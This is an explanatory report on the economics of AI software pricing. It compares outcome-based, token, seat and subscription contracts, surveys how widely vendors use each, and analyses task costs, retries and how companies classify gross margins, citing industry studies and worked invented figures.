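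In *Outcome-based software pricing* (2026), a review of 65 software companies by the consultancy AlixPartners, the companies that accept the risk of poor performance are mostly those with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. Of the nine with more than $5 billion, seven leave the risk with the customer. This doesn't support the idea that risk is the main obstacle to payment by result. If it were, large vendors should offer such pricing more often than small ones, because they can absorb a bad month. The comparison is rough, because the companies that take the risk are also concentrated in customer service and transaction processing, where results are easier to measure, and because large vendors have more seat revenue to protect.

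The difficulty of negotiating and running the contract is a better explanation. Bain reports that many vendors find outcome deals slow to negotiate and hard to bill at scale. Even Sierra, which sells on these terms, warns of "endless debate" when nobody can tell whether the software produced the result. The accounting is also harder because, as EY's *SaaS* explains, a vendor that promises delivery books revenue differently from one that promises access.

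Agreeing on an outcome costs about the same for a small deal as for a large one. If it takes $50,000 of lawyers' and managers' time, that is 25% of a $200,000 contract but 1% of a $5 million one. Individually negotiated outcome contracts should therefore appear mainly in very large deals, such as those Salesforce offers its biggest customers. Smaller buyers should see outcome pricing mainly where the vendor can write one definition of the outcome and apply it to millions of similar tasks, as in customer support.

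In a related theory by Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis, a fixed price gives the seller a stronger reason to cut costs, while paying the seller's costs makes it easier to change plans when a project is complex. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos note that their own model leads to the same prediction about how the choice between a fixed price and hourly billing shifts as work gets more complex. Finding more hourly billing in complex projects would therefore not show which explanation is right.

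### When paying for one thing harms another

Payment by result can backfire even when the result is easy to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why with the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The scores are objective, but teachers may raise them by taking time away from curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't measure. A fixed salary can then be better than any bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the rewards should be for other parts that compete with it for time. The argument doesn't require a worker who dislikes risk, so it also applies to the AI vendor with a million tasks.

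Suppose a vendor charges a retailer for each support conversation its AI resolves, and its engineers have 100 hours to improve the AI. An hour spent getting more conversations counted as resolved earns the vendor $20 in fees. An hour spent making answers more accurate saves the retailer $50 in lost customers but earns the vendor nothing (the figures are invented). A vendor that looks only at this month's fees will spend all 100 hours on raising the count. Doubling the fee per resolution strengthens that incentive. Under a flat fee, the vendor earns the same however it spends the hours, and the retailer can ask it to work on accuracy.

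A vendor that wants to keep the customer will care somewhat about accuracy. How much it cares depends on whether the customer can detect bad answers, and the invoice doesn't help the customer do that.

As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating the parts of a job that are easy to measure from those that are not. A school could have one teacher teach basic skills, with a bonus for results, and another teach higher-level thinking on a salary. By the same logic, a retailer could pay an AI vendor per solved parcel query and leave complaints to salaried staff. The remedy fails when the two parts are inseparable, as in an answer about a refund, which has to be both quick and correct.

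The same problem limits what monitoring can achieve. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos point out that a seller who knows what the buyer records may try to improve the records instead of the work itself. Measurement noise then falls less than the amount of data suggests.

### Tokens, flat fees and the hidden choice of model

The alternatives to payment by result also have problems. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) argues that a fee per token can reward an AI provider for wordy answers, while a flat subscription can reward it for lowering quality to save money. For example, a provider paid $10 per million tokens earns more if an answer is twice as long as necessary, and one paid $20 a month keeps more of the fee if it uses half the computing.

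Their evidence for the second effect is that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two changes: the model began setting its own thinking time, and the default effort level became medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret these changes as raising the provider's profit. The changes were also meant to give users faster replies, so the case is consistent with the argument but does not show that the pricing caused the changes. Microsoft, which sells AI both by subscription and by use, supported the work and employs one of the authors.

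Under either kind of fee, the buyer usually can't see which model did the job. A provider asked to summarise medical records can use a cheap model and keep the difference. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses this choice without assuming that the seller dislikes risk. The buyer pays the seller a share a of the value of the work, and the seller secretly picks a model and a number of tokens. Each extra token adds less value than the last, up to a ceiling M that depends on the model. Each model also has a threshold τ, the smallest share at which it is worth the seller spending any tokens. If a > τ, the value of the work is M(1 − τ/a). The buyer keeps (1 − a) of this value and does best at a = √τ, provided the seller sticks with the same model.

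In another invented example, a cheap model has a ceiling of 60 and a threshold of 0.04, and a strong one has a ceiling of 80 and a threshold of 0.10. If the seller's share is √0.04, or 20%, it uses the cheap model and produces work worth 48, of which the buyer keeps 38.4. The seller would switch to the strong model only if its share rose to about 73%. The work would then be worth 69, but the buyer would keep only 19, so the buyer is better off with the cheap model.

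In this example, the buyer can measure quality perfectly and nobody minds risk, yet payment by result is weak and doesn't get the buyer the better model. A higher share makes the seller work harder, but the buyer also pays more for work it would have received anyway, and the seller can't pay the buyer an advance to make up for this. Sreenivas and Larson also tested the model on six pairs of freely downloadable AI models, using mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning algorithms playing the buyer and the seller ended up with contracts close to those the theory predicts.

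Another solution is for the buyer to check the work. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the buyer can afford an inspection that reveals which model the seller used, the seller cannot cheat. Cheaper, less certain checks can also help. In an experiment that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe, the seller chose among three OpenAI models that are now old, the best of which was GPT-4o. The buyer could see the length of each answer for free and could pay to compare it with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for each long answer without checking it, compared short answers with the reference, and paid $0.47 for those that did well. The buyer's benefit was 14% higher than under the best contract based on length alone.

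The contract works because the better model wrote long answers more often. A real seller could make its cheap model write longer answers and collect the $0.03. The calculation leaves this possibility out because Saig and colleagues assume each model's scores stay the same during the contract.

### How many vendors charge by result

Fin has charged per resolution since March 2023, so other vendors have had more than three years to copy its pricing. Four recent counts of how many sell this way differ widely.

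The most transparent source is *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026), which records the published prices of 75 AI offerings in September 2026. It includes every company on the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of prominent AI companies. Those 50 companies account for 52 of the offerings, because OpenAI and Anthropic each appear twice. Only one of the 52, the support vendor Sierra, stated that it charges by outcome, and it published no rates. Another 23 disclosed neither their prices nor how they charge. Of the 29 that disclosed how they charge, 16 (55%) sold subscriptions with a usage quota, such as a monthly allowance of credits, and seven charged only by use.

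The share of offerings that charge by outcome depends heavily on the 23 with no published price. If none of them charges by outcome, the share is one in 52, or 2%. If they all do, it is 24 in 52, or 46%. The true figure is probably much closer to the low end, but it may well be above 2%. At least 12 of the 23 ask buyers to book a demonstration or contact the sales team, and an individually negotiated outcome contract would not appear on a public price page. OpenAI's recent deals with major customers, for example, would not be counted.

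Bain finds that about 10% of the companies it examined charge for AI by outcome, 55% by output and 35% by effort. According to Gupta, the analysis covers about 200 companies that sell software to businesses and publish their prices. AlixPartners found that four of 65 companies (6%) use outcome-based pricing as their main model, and that none add it as a second layer to another model.

ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) gives a much higher figure. In this survey of more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products, 23% said they used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% in ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (2026), published six months earlier.

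| Source | Whom it counted | What had to be outcome-based | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | 29 offerings from prominent AI companies, from public pages | The main plan that a typical buyer would choose | 3% |
| AlixPartners | 65 large software companies and AI competitors | The company's main pricing model | 6% |
| Bain | Companies with AI meters, from public prices | The meter for AI | About 10% |
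| ICONIQ | About 305 executives, by survey | Any of the company's pricing models | 23% |

Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. Executives in the survey could name several pricing models, and the average company used 1.7. SaaStr reports that 57% named subscriptions and 42% named consumption, which add up to more than 100% with the 23% for outcome pricing. If outcome pricing accounts for 23 of every 170 answers, its share of models in use is about 14%, not far from Bain's 10%. A company that charges by result for one product and by subscription for five others counts toward the survey's 23%, but a count of main pricing models would probably list it under subscriptions.

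The measured share also depends heavily on which companies are sampled. The study has a separate historical panel that includes some companies Gupta chose for their unusual pricing. In September 2026, outcome pricing appeared on 11% of the panel's observable pages, compared with 3% of those from the Forbes list. The 11% represents three companies, all in customer service.

Definitions of outcome pricing also differ. Gupta counts Salesforce's charge per conversation as outcome pricing but notes that it is a borderline case. By Bain's test, Salesforce is charging for an output, since the customer pays whether or not the conversation helps. Executives answering a survey can use any definition, and "outcome-based" is a flattering description. A separate survey of 148 startup founders, cited by Gupta, found 24%, almost the same as ICONIQ's figure. That suggests the higher number comes from asking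 companies about their own pricing, not from which companies were asked.

If both surveys had about 300 respondents, the rise from 18% to 23% could easily be due to chance.

All four sources have a commercial interest in the subject. ICONIQ invests in software companies, including some of those in its material. Bain and AlixPartners sell advice to companies that are deciding what to charge. Gupta works for Stripe, whose billing business benefits when pricing becomes complicated, although the study excludes Stripe from its sample and a second person checked a fifth of the entries. These interests don't all favour the same answer, because a consultancy can sell advice whether or not outcome pricing is spreading, while an investor in AI companies gains more if pricing appears to be changing fast.

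The consulting firm McKinsey has said that about a quarter of its global fees come from outcome-based pricing, according to Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos. This is a share of revenue, not of companies, and it may include contracts in which only part of the fee depends on the result.

The evidence fits the contract model in one respect, because pure outcome pricing is rare and mixed pricing is common. AlixPartners found that 72% of the companies in its sample combined their main pricing model with some charge for consumption. The paper that presents the contract model describes such agreement as a sign that the model is plausible, not a test of it.

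The model explains the most common practice less well. About four in five vendors that introduce AI pricing sell capacity, according to Bain, and Gupta's quotas are mostly the same thing. In the model's terms, a capacity charge is close to a fixed fee, which should dominate only where both signals are very noisy. But vendors can count tokens and credits precisely. Bain gives two reasons that don't involve noise. Finance departments find a fixed commitment easier to approve, and vendors keep the money for whatever the customer doesn't use.

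### Why customer support is the main case

In customer support, it is unusually easy to tell who did the work when an AI answers a question and no employee takes part. Measuring whether the answer helped is less exact, because vendors count a customer's silence as success, but the contract can at least state a rule that both sides can apply. If an employee edits every reply, the vendor and the buyer end up arguing about who solved the problem.

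Support buyers can also compare the price of AI with what they already pay. AlixPartners points out that a company can divide an employee's cost per shift by the number of tickets the employee handles. If a shift costs $240 and covers 40 tickets, the human price is $6 per ticket, and a buyer can see that an AI price of $1 is cheap. Few companies know what they pay for one good marketing idea or one sound hiring decision, so AI prices for that work are harder to judge.

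Elsewhere, at least one of these conditions is usually missing. Bain notes that marketing teams often dispute which campaign produced a sale, that personnel decisions involve many people and systems, and that nobody measures software engineers' productivity consistently. For the last reason, Cognition bases its guarantee for its coding agent on an estimate of hours.

A switch to outcome pricing in customer support can also be a price cut. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, replaced a fee of $1.00 per conversation with $0.50 per resolved conversation. It reports that its AI resolves 65% of conversations. At that rate, a customer with 100 conversations would pay $32.50 instead of $100, and HubSpot would have had to charge $1.54 per resolution to earn the same revenue. Some of the new plan's appeal probably comes from the lower price rather than from paying by result.

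If customer support remains the main use for outcome pricing, its share of the market limits how far that pricing can spread. In the ICONIQ survey, customer support fell from third to sixth place among the uses companies were building for, while financial services and healthcare rose, according to SaaStr. Results in those two fields can take longer to appear.

### Payment by result outside support

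The clearest example from another field is Riskified, which screens online orders for fraud. When a cardholder disputes a payment as fraudulent, the bank can take the money back from the shop in what is called a chargeback. According to Bain, Riskified guarantees the orders it approves against chargebacks and charges a percentage of each order's value. This meets Bain's test for payment by result, because Riskified pays when its judgment is wrong. The result is also easy to establish, since a chargeback has a date and an amount, and Riskified and the shop don't have to agree on whether it happened.

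Suppose the fee is 0.5% and a shop sends 10,000 orders of $100 each. If the vendor approves 9,500, it earns $4,750. If 28 of those turn out to be fraudulent, it pays out $2,800 and keeps $1,950 before its other costs.

Even this contract rewards only part of what the shop wants. The vendor earns $0.50 on a $100 order and risks $100, so it should reject any order with a fraud risk above 0.5%. If the goods cost the shop $70, an honest order brings in a profit of $30 and a fraudulent one loses $70, so the shop and the vendor together would gain from approving orders with a fraud risk of up to 30%. They would gain from an order with a 2% risk, for example, but the vendor would lose money on average by approving it. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem again, since the vendor pays for fraud but not for turning away honest customers. The shop could correct it by requiring a minimum approval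 rate.

HighRadius, which automates the collection of unpaid invoices, is testing prices tied to outcomes, according to Bain. The amount collected is easy to measure, but it is hard to attribute to the software because many of the customers who owe money would have paid without a reminder. HubSpot charges $1.00 for each sales lead that its AI recommends for outreach and presents this as payment for results. Under Bain's test, a recommended lead is only an output, but HubSpot says that the buyer pays when a prospect "gets qualified". Whether this counts as payment for results therefore depends on how strictly the AI qualifies prospects, and HubSpot earns more when the AI is lenient.

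Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos mention an older example of payment by result, the recovery audit, in which a firm searches a client's accounts for money owed to the client and takes a share of what it recovers. The client wasn't looking for the money, so there is little doubt about who found it. A company that uses AI to read invoices could sell the same service on the same terms.

Bargaining power may also decide which customers can pay by result. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few providers dominate the AI market, only the largest customers will be able to negotiate such terms. OpenAI's offer to some major customers would fit that prediction, but a provider facing strong competition might make the same offer to win those customers.

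Bain expects outcome pricing to stay fairly narrow for several years, while AlixPartners expects more companies to use it as more kinds of work come to resemble support. Gupta predicts that it will spread only where both sides can observe, attribute and audit an event. Under Gupta's test, the prediction fails if three or more companies in a field without such an event publish outcome prices within two to three years.

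## What a completed task costs its seller

A vendor that charges only for results has to pay for its failures out of what it earns on its successes. Its profit depends on how often the AI succeeds as well as on what each attempt costs, and vendors publish the first number far more often than the second. When the retailer's customer asks about a late parcel, the vendor may have to pay for:

- model calls, to read the message, find the right help article, write a reply and perhaps check it
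- retries, when a step fails and the AI tries again
- tools and hosting, such as looking up the order and running the servers
- human review, if the vendor employs people to check replies or take over difficult cases
- setup, which means connecting the AI to the retailer's systems and testing it

Setup is a one-time cost for each customer, and the other costs recur with each conversation. Retries are especially hard to budget for. ICONIQ describes a workflow budgeted at $0.10 a run whose cost rose past $1.50 as the agents retried and corrected themselves.

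### The cost of a paid task

Suppose an attempt costs the vendor c on average and a share s of attempts succeeds. Then N attempts cost Nc and produce Ns successes, so each success costs c/s. If the vendor charges p for a success and nothing for a failure, its gross margin is 1 − c/(ps), and it breaks even when s = c/p. The table uses Fin's price of $0.99 and invented costs.

| Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per paid task | Gross margin |
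|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 60% | $0.33 | 66% |
| $0.20 | 30% | $0.67 | 33% |
| $0.40 | 60% | $0.67 | 33% |
| $0.40 | 30% | $1.33 | −35% |

Halving the success rate raises the cost per paid task exactly as much as doubling the cost of an attempt.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ratio, c/s, for a model that retries one problem until it gets the answer right. If every try has the same chance s of success, whatever happened before, the model needs 1/s tries on average. A vendor that retries the same task relies on that assumption, which often doesn't hold in practice. A support vendor that attempts each of many conversations once doesn't need it, because c/s is just the cost per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

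The success rate in the formula is the share of attempts the vendor can bill, which can be higher than the share that solved the customer's problem. In the earlier invoice, 650 of 1,000 chats counted as resolutions under Fin's rules, although 120 of those customers had given up. At $0.20 a chat, the vendor spends $0.31 per billed resolution and $0.38 per solved problem.

Fin's history shows how much the success rate affects the cost of a completed task. In *The Customer Service Revolution*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, chief executive Eoghan McCabe recalled hearing before the launch that each resolution would cost $1.21. The company charged $0.99 anyway, lost money on each one, and later reached what he called "software-level gross margins". According to VentureBeat, Fin's resolution rate was 23% at launch and has since risen to an average of 67%. If the $1.21 forecast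 assumed a rate of about 23%, each attempt cost about $0.28. At the same cost per attempt, a 67% rate would bring the cost per resolution down to about $0.42, a margin of 58% on the $0.99 price.

So the higher rate alone could have turned the loss into a healthy margin, though McCabe gave no figure for it. Fergal Reid, who leads Fin's AI group, said in the same interview that tokens had become much cheaper, which lowers the cost of an attempt, but that Fin now did more work on each question, which raises it.

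### People and setup

If the vendor's staff review a share h of attempts at a cost of r each, the cost per paid task becomes (c + hr)/s. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on a conversation costs $1.00, five times as much as the AI's attempt in the first row of the table. Reviewing 10% of conversations raises the cost per resolution from $0.33 to $0.50 and cuts the margin from 66% to 49%. Reviewing 30% cuts the margin to 16%, and the vendor loses money if it reviews more than about 39%.

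Almost half of the companies ICONIQ surveyed said that a human had to step in on at least 30% of their agents' tasks. Only 5% rarely needed a human, according to SaaStr (2026). The companies use these agents internally for many kinds of work, so the results don't give a value of h for a support vendor, but they suggest that a value near zero is optimistic.

When Fin hands a chat to a person, the retailer pays that person, but a company that sells the whole job has to employ people for the hard cases itself. Suppose a vendor promises to resolve all 10,000 of the retailer's monthly emails, and its staff handle the 4,000 that the AI can't. McCabe put the full cost of a human resolution at $26 in his own company and said that some companies report as little as $5. Even at $5, the vendor would spend $20,000 a month on people and $2,000 on the AI, or $2.20 per email. Raising the AI's success rate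 from 60% to 70% would save the vendor $5,000 a month, compared with $2,000 if inference were free.

Setup adds F/n to the cost of each task, where F is the cost of preparing the system for a customer and n is the number of tasks that customer eventually pays for. If an engineer's work costs $4,000, setup adds about $0.06 per resolution over a year for a retailer with 6,000 resolutions a month, and $3.33 for one with 100. Vendors therefore usually reserve their engineers for large customers and have small ones do the setup themselves. Half of the companies in the ICONIQ survey plan to expand their use of "forward-deployed engineers", who work directly with customers, according to SaaStr.

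### Hard tasks and heavy users

An average cost of $0.20 and an average success rate of 60% can combine two very different kinds of conversation. In an invented case with these averages, an easy conversation costs $0.10 and the AI resolves 72% of them, while a hard one costs $0.60 and the AI resolves 12%.

| | Conversations | Cost | Paid resolutions | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | $800 | 5,760 | $5,702 | $4,902 |
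| Hard | 2,000 | $1,200 | 240 | $238 | −$962 |
| Total | 10,000 | $2,000 | 6,000 | $5,940 | $3,940 |

The vendor spends $5.00 for each hard conversation the AI resolves. It would earn $962 more by passing all the hard ones straight to the retailer's staff, but 240 customers would lose a quick answer. With the same AI and the same price, a second retailer with hard questions in 60% of its conversations would cost $4,000 to serve and bring in $3,564, a loss of $436.

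The best measurements of this spread in cost come from coding. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software repairs from a standard test. The most expensive repair used about 7 million more tokens, on average, than the cheapest. The more expensive repairs also succeeded less often.

Repeated runs of the same repair also varied in cost. The most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and up to 30 times as much in extreme cases. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a much smaller spread, a factor of 1.34, across reruns of identical instructions. For a vendor with thousands of tasks, differences between runs largely average out, but differences between tasks don't if one customer sends mostly hard ones.

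Vendors can't easily identify expensive tasks beforehand. Models' forecasts of their own token use correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most and were systematically too low. Human experts' time estimates predicted token use only moderately well. Of the repairs they thought would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair they thought would take over an hour.

Failures also tend to cost more than successes. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on 100 repairs that none of them completed than on 230 that all of them did. The researchers suggest that the models can't detect when a task is hopeless, so they keep rereading and re-editing the same files. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found the same pattern across 35 successive releases of a coding agent.

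The simple formula therefore understates how much the margin shrinks when success rates fall. If a success costs $0.15 and a failure $0.275, the average attempt costs $0.20 at a success rate of 60%, as before, but almost $0.24 at 30%. At the lower rate, the cost per paid task is then $0.79, not the $0.67 given by the simple formula, and the margin is 20%, not 33%.

Retrying failed tasks raises the average cost of a completed task when some tasks are much harder than others. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%. If each attempt costs c, the first attempt completes half the tasks at an average cost of 2c per completed task. Nine in ten of the failed tasks are hard, so a second attempt raises the completed share only to 59%, and the average cost rises to about 2.5c. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the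 second attempt would raise the share to 75% and the average cost would stay at 2c.

Huang then replayed recorded runs of one coding agent on 500 repairs. With one attempt, the agent completed 59.7% of them at $0.70 each. With up to four attempts, it completed 70.0% at $1.32 each. Each additional repair completed on the second attempt cost about $3, rising to about $7 on the third and $10 on the fourth.

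Suppose a vendor charges $2 per completed repair. On 100 repair tasks, it earns $78 after inference costs if it makes one attempt at each, but only $47 if it allows up to four. With retries, the average cost per completed repair is $1.32, still well below the price, yet the vendor earns more by stopping after one attempt and leaving ten more repairs undone. The retries in Huang's data start from scratch, and an agent that learned from its failed attempt might do better. In simulated airline and telecom support, allowing four attempts raised the cost per success by 24%, compared with 90% for the coding agent.

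Heavy users reduce margins in the same way under a flat subscription. If 95 subscribers who pay $20 a month each use $5 of inference and five use $300, the margin on a typical subscriber is 75%, but the overall margin is about 1%. Cursor, which sells an AI tool for programmers, has had this problem on a large scale. Newcomer reported that Cursor's biggest losses came from individual developers who ran up large bills on its subscriptions, and that its contracts with big companies, which charge for both seats and usage, had far better margins.

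Model developers accept similar losses. A subscriber to Anthropic's $200 coding plan could use up to about $5,000 of computing a month, according to a Forbes report summarised by The Decoder. Average use may be far lower.

### Who gains when the AI gets cheaper or better

The vendor's pricing method determines who benefits first when inference gets cheaper. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 conversations a month, each attempt to resolve one costs the vendor $0.20, and 60% of attempts succeed. The vendor could bill the same $5,940 a month by charging $594 for each of ten seats, 2.97 times its own cost for tokens, or $0.99 per resolution. The table shows the bill and the vendor's profit after inference costs.

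| Contract | At the start | Inference costs half as much | 75% succeed instead of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | $5,940; $3,940 | $5,940; $4,940 | $5,940; $3,940 |
| Tokens | $5,940; $3,940 | $2,970; $1,970 | $5,940; $3,940 |
| Results | $5,940; $3,940 | $5,940; $4,940 | $7,425; $5,425 |

If the price of inference halves, a vendor that charges per seat or per result keeps the whole saving until the customer negotiates a lower price. If the vendor instead charges for tokens at a fixed percentage markup, the customer's bill and the vendor's profit both halve. They also halve if the vendor finds a way to do the job with half as many tokens.

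A better success rate raises the vendor's revenue only under the contract for results. The retailer then pays $1,485 more, but its staff have 1,500 fewer emails to answer. Under a seat or token contract, the retailer gets the same improvement at no extra charge. The seat vendor may even lose $594 a month for each seat the retailer cancels as a result.

Savings of this size do occur. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with its previous model, Opus 5, which appeared in a document meant to attract shareholders. If model calls were the vendor's only cost, a 40% cut would lower the cost of an attempt from $0.20 to $0.12 and raise the margin on a $0.99 resolution from 66% to 80%.

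Among companies in the ICONIQ survey that charge by consumption, 84% pass at least some of the cost of inference on to the customer and 15% bear all of it themselves, according to SaaStr. Passing on the cost protects the vendor when a task takes more tokens than expected, but the vendor also gives up part of the gain when inference gets cheaper.

### The margins companies report

The fullest figures on gross margins come from the two ICONIQ surveys that also asked about pricing. In December 2025, ICONIQ surveyed about 300 executives, mostly from American firms with revenue under $100 million. It ran the second survey in the second quarter of 2026. Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* (2026) separates out the first survey's results for application products, the category closest to the vendors discussed here.

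| Survey | Products | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) | 2027 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All AI products | 41% | 45% | 52% | |
| December 2025 | Applications | 33% | 38% | 45% | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | All AI products | | 45% | 53% | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Applications | | | | 60% |

At a margin of 38%, a vendor that charges $0.99 spends about $0.61 on each sale. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are executives' expectations, and they are hard to reconcile because application products would have to gain 15 percentage points in a year, moving from seven points below the average to one point above it. The second survey probably covered different companies or classified their products differently.

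OpenAI and Anthropic's recent forecasting errors are a reason to distrust such forecasts. In *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*, Muppidi reports that the cost of cloud servers had grown faster than OpenAI's revenue. If the largest sellers of inference can't predict their margins, the companies that buy it from them are unlikely to predict their own much better.

An average is also a poor guide to any one business. *Built on Borrowed Intelligence*, by the accounting consultancy Uniqus, estimates that payments to model developers take 15% to 30% of revenue at companies that sell AI to large businesses, and 35% to 70% at makers of coding and productivity tools. It puts gross margins at 60% to 75% for the first group and 25% to 65% for the second.

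The best subscription software companies can expect gross margins above 80%, according to Upstarts Media. Snowflake, which stores and analyses business data, is a closer comparison because it also has to pay for computing whenever a customer uses its product. Its gross margin rose from 59% in the year to January 2021 to 68% three years later, then slipped to 67%, according to the data site istock.tw. The executives ICONIQ surveyed expect their gross margins to rise by 14 percentage points in two years, though from a lower starting point. Gross margin leaves out the costs of research, sales and administration, and after those Snowflake made an operating loss equal to 40% of revenue in the year to January 2025.

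### What counts as a cost of revenue

Gross margin depends on which expenses a company includes in its cost of revenue, the direct cost of delivering what it sold. For example, a hypothetical application company has $10 million in revenue.

| Expense | Amount | Where else the company might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying customers | $3.0 million | |
| Hosting and tools | $0.5 million | |
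| People who check the AI's work | $1.5 million | Research, because their corrections help train the AI |
| Engineers who set up customers' systems | $1.0 million | Sales |
| Inference for free users | $1.0 million | Marketing |

The gross margin is 30% if the company counts every item as cost of revenue and 65% if it records the last three elsewhere. Its overall profit or loss is the same in both cases.

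Some startups classify part of their inference costs as marketing, and The Information names Cursor as one of them. It also reports that Cursor's gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter ending January 2026. To compare that margin with another company's, a reader has to know how each company classified the cost of inference for users who don't pay.

PitchBook (2026) estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion on inference for free users and that its 33% gross margin is calculated after deducting this cost. On 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion (Fortune, 2026), counting that spending as marketing would raise the margin to about 55%. Epoch AI, a research group, counts spending on free users as a cost of running models in its analysis of OpenAI.

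Free use is arguably marketing, since some free users later pay. a16z argues that investors should judge a free tier by how many users convert to paid plans and how long they stay, rather than by early gross margins. That is a good reason to tolerate the expense, but investors still need to see it, and a company can show it by reporting the cost of free users separately from its margin on paying customers.

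The pay of engineers who work with customers is harder to classify. According to SaaStr, 38% of companies in the ICONIQ survey said these engineers' main role was driving revenue, the most common answer. Many companies link the engineers' bonuses to renewals and further sales. A company that sees them as salespeople may well record their pay as a sales expense. But if an engineer has to spend six weeks on the AI before it works for a new customer, those weeks are part of what the customer bought.

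A company can also record its human reviewers' wages as research instead of a cost of sales, and this matters most for companies that sell finished work. An investor who sees a 65% gross margin might conclude that the AI does nearly everything when people are doing much of the work. The simplest check is to divide the number of staff who work on customers' tasks by the number of tasks completed, and see whether the ratio falls as the company grows. If it doesn't, the company has the economics of an outsourcing firm, whatever its gross margin.

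### Ways to cut the cost

The cheapest way to cut costs is to stop making model calls that nobody needs. An assistant that Intercom sold to support staff used to suggest prompts. The suggestions accounted for nearly half of the product's operating cost, but under 1% of users used them. Removing them doubled the product's margin, according to Intercom's head of pricing, quoted by the billing company Chargebee.

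Routing sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well enough. Erol and colleagues show that the right choice depends on the task, using models from 2024 and early 2025. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about a four-hundredth as much per correct answer as OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length. On difficult competition mathematics, where a human expert took over whenever that was cheaper, the cost per problem was $15.33 with the small model and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini. The small model's tokens cost less, but it failed so often that the expert did most of the work.

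Routing can raise the margin without raising profit much. Suppose the support vendor sends 70% of its conversations to a model that costs $0.05 and the rest to the $0.20 model, and its overall success rate falls from 60% to 50%. The average attempt now costs $0.095, and the gross margin rises from 66% to 81%. But profit on 10,000 conversations rises only from $3,940 to $4,000, because the vendor loses 1,000 resolutions at $0.99 each. The retailer's staff also have 1,000 more emails to answer.

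Caching lowers the cost of sending a model the same text repeatedly. An agent typically sends the whole history of a task at every step, and with caching the provider stores the text it has already processed and charges less when it is sent again. According to ICONIQ's *AI Economics is a Design Problem* (2026), the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase says it halved its AI spending through caching, routing and cheaper open models, while its token use kept growing. This is Coinbase's own account, and it doesn't establish whether the work stayed as good.

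Bai and colleagues found that even with caching on, the text that the models read accounted for most of the cost of coding agents. Cutting that text can raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens an agent received from its tools. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again. The same paper cites a comparison in which the cost of completing the same software feature with the same model varied about 2.5-fold, depending on the program that surrounded the model.

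The largest claimed savings come from training a model for one job. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Cursor's gross margin was slightly positive by April 2026 and credits Cursor's own model, Composer, along with cheaper routing. Large companies had also grown to about 60% of Cursor's revenue, and Cursor made a profit on them but still not on individual developers, so the shift toward large companies may explain some of the improvement.

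Intercom replaced the third-party model that wrote Fin's answers with its own model, Apex, built on an open model. It told VentureBeat that Apex costs about a fifth as much to run as the leading general models and resolves 73.1% of conversations, against 71.1% for GPT-5.4. One large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75%, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*. The price stayed at $0.99. Intercom reported all these results itself and chose which customer to mention.

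Using its own model also moves some of Intercom's costs out of gross margin. Payments to a model developer are a cost of revenue, while researchers' salaries usually count as research expense. Intercom's AI group grew from about six people to 60 in three years. If each costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure), the group costs $18 million a year, or $0.17 for each of the roughly 2 million conversations Fin resolves a week. If an attempt cost $0.20 with the old model and $0.04 with Apex, the saving would be about $0.23 per resolution, and the group's cost would offset three-quarters of it. At twice the volume, it would offset less than half. Training a model therefore makes most sense for a vendor that already handles a great many conversations.

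## The market for model output

Intercom has trained its own models, but few other application companies have. Most buy inference from a model developer or a cloud company, so the cost of a finished task depends heavily on another company's prices. Model output trades like a commodity in some ways, because sellers publish a price per unit and several may offer the same model. But the usual unit, the token, measures how much text a model processes, which is a poor guide to how much work it gets done.

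### How sellers charge for tokens

Sellers quote prices per million tokens. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe four kinds of token that they meter:

- input tokens, the text that the buyer sends
- output tokens, the text that the model writes back
- reasoning tokens, which some models write while working towards an answer
- cached tokens, input that the seller has kept from an earlier request

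Output costs more than input because a model can read a prompt in one pass but has to write its answer step by step. Demirer and colleagues found that output costs three times as much as input for the median model in their data. The Main Thread, a newsletter, says four to five times. Both figures may be right, since Demirer and colleagues found larger multiples among more capable models.

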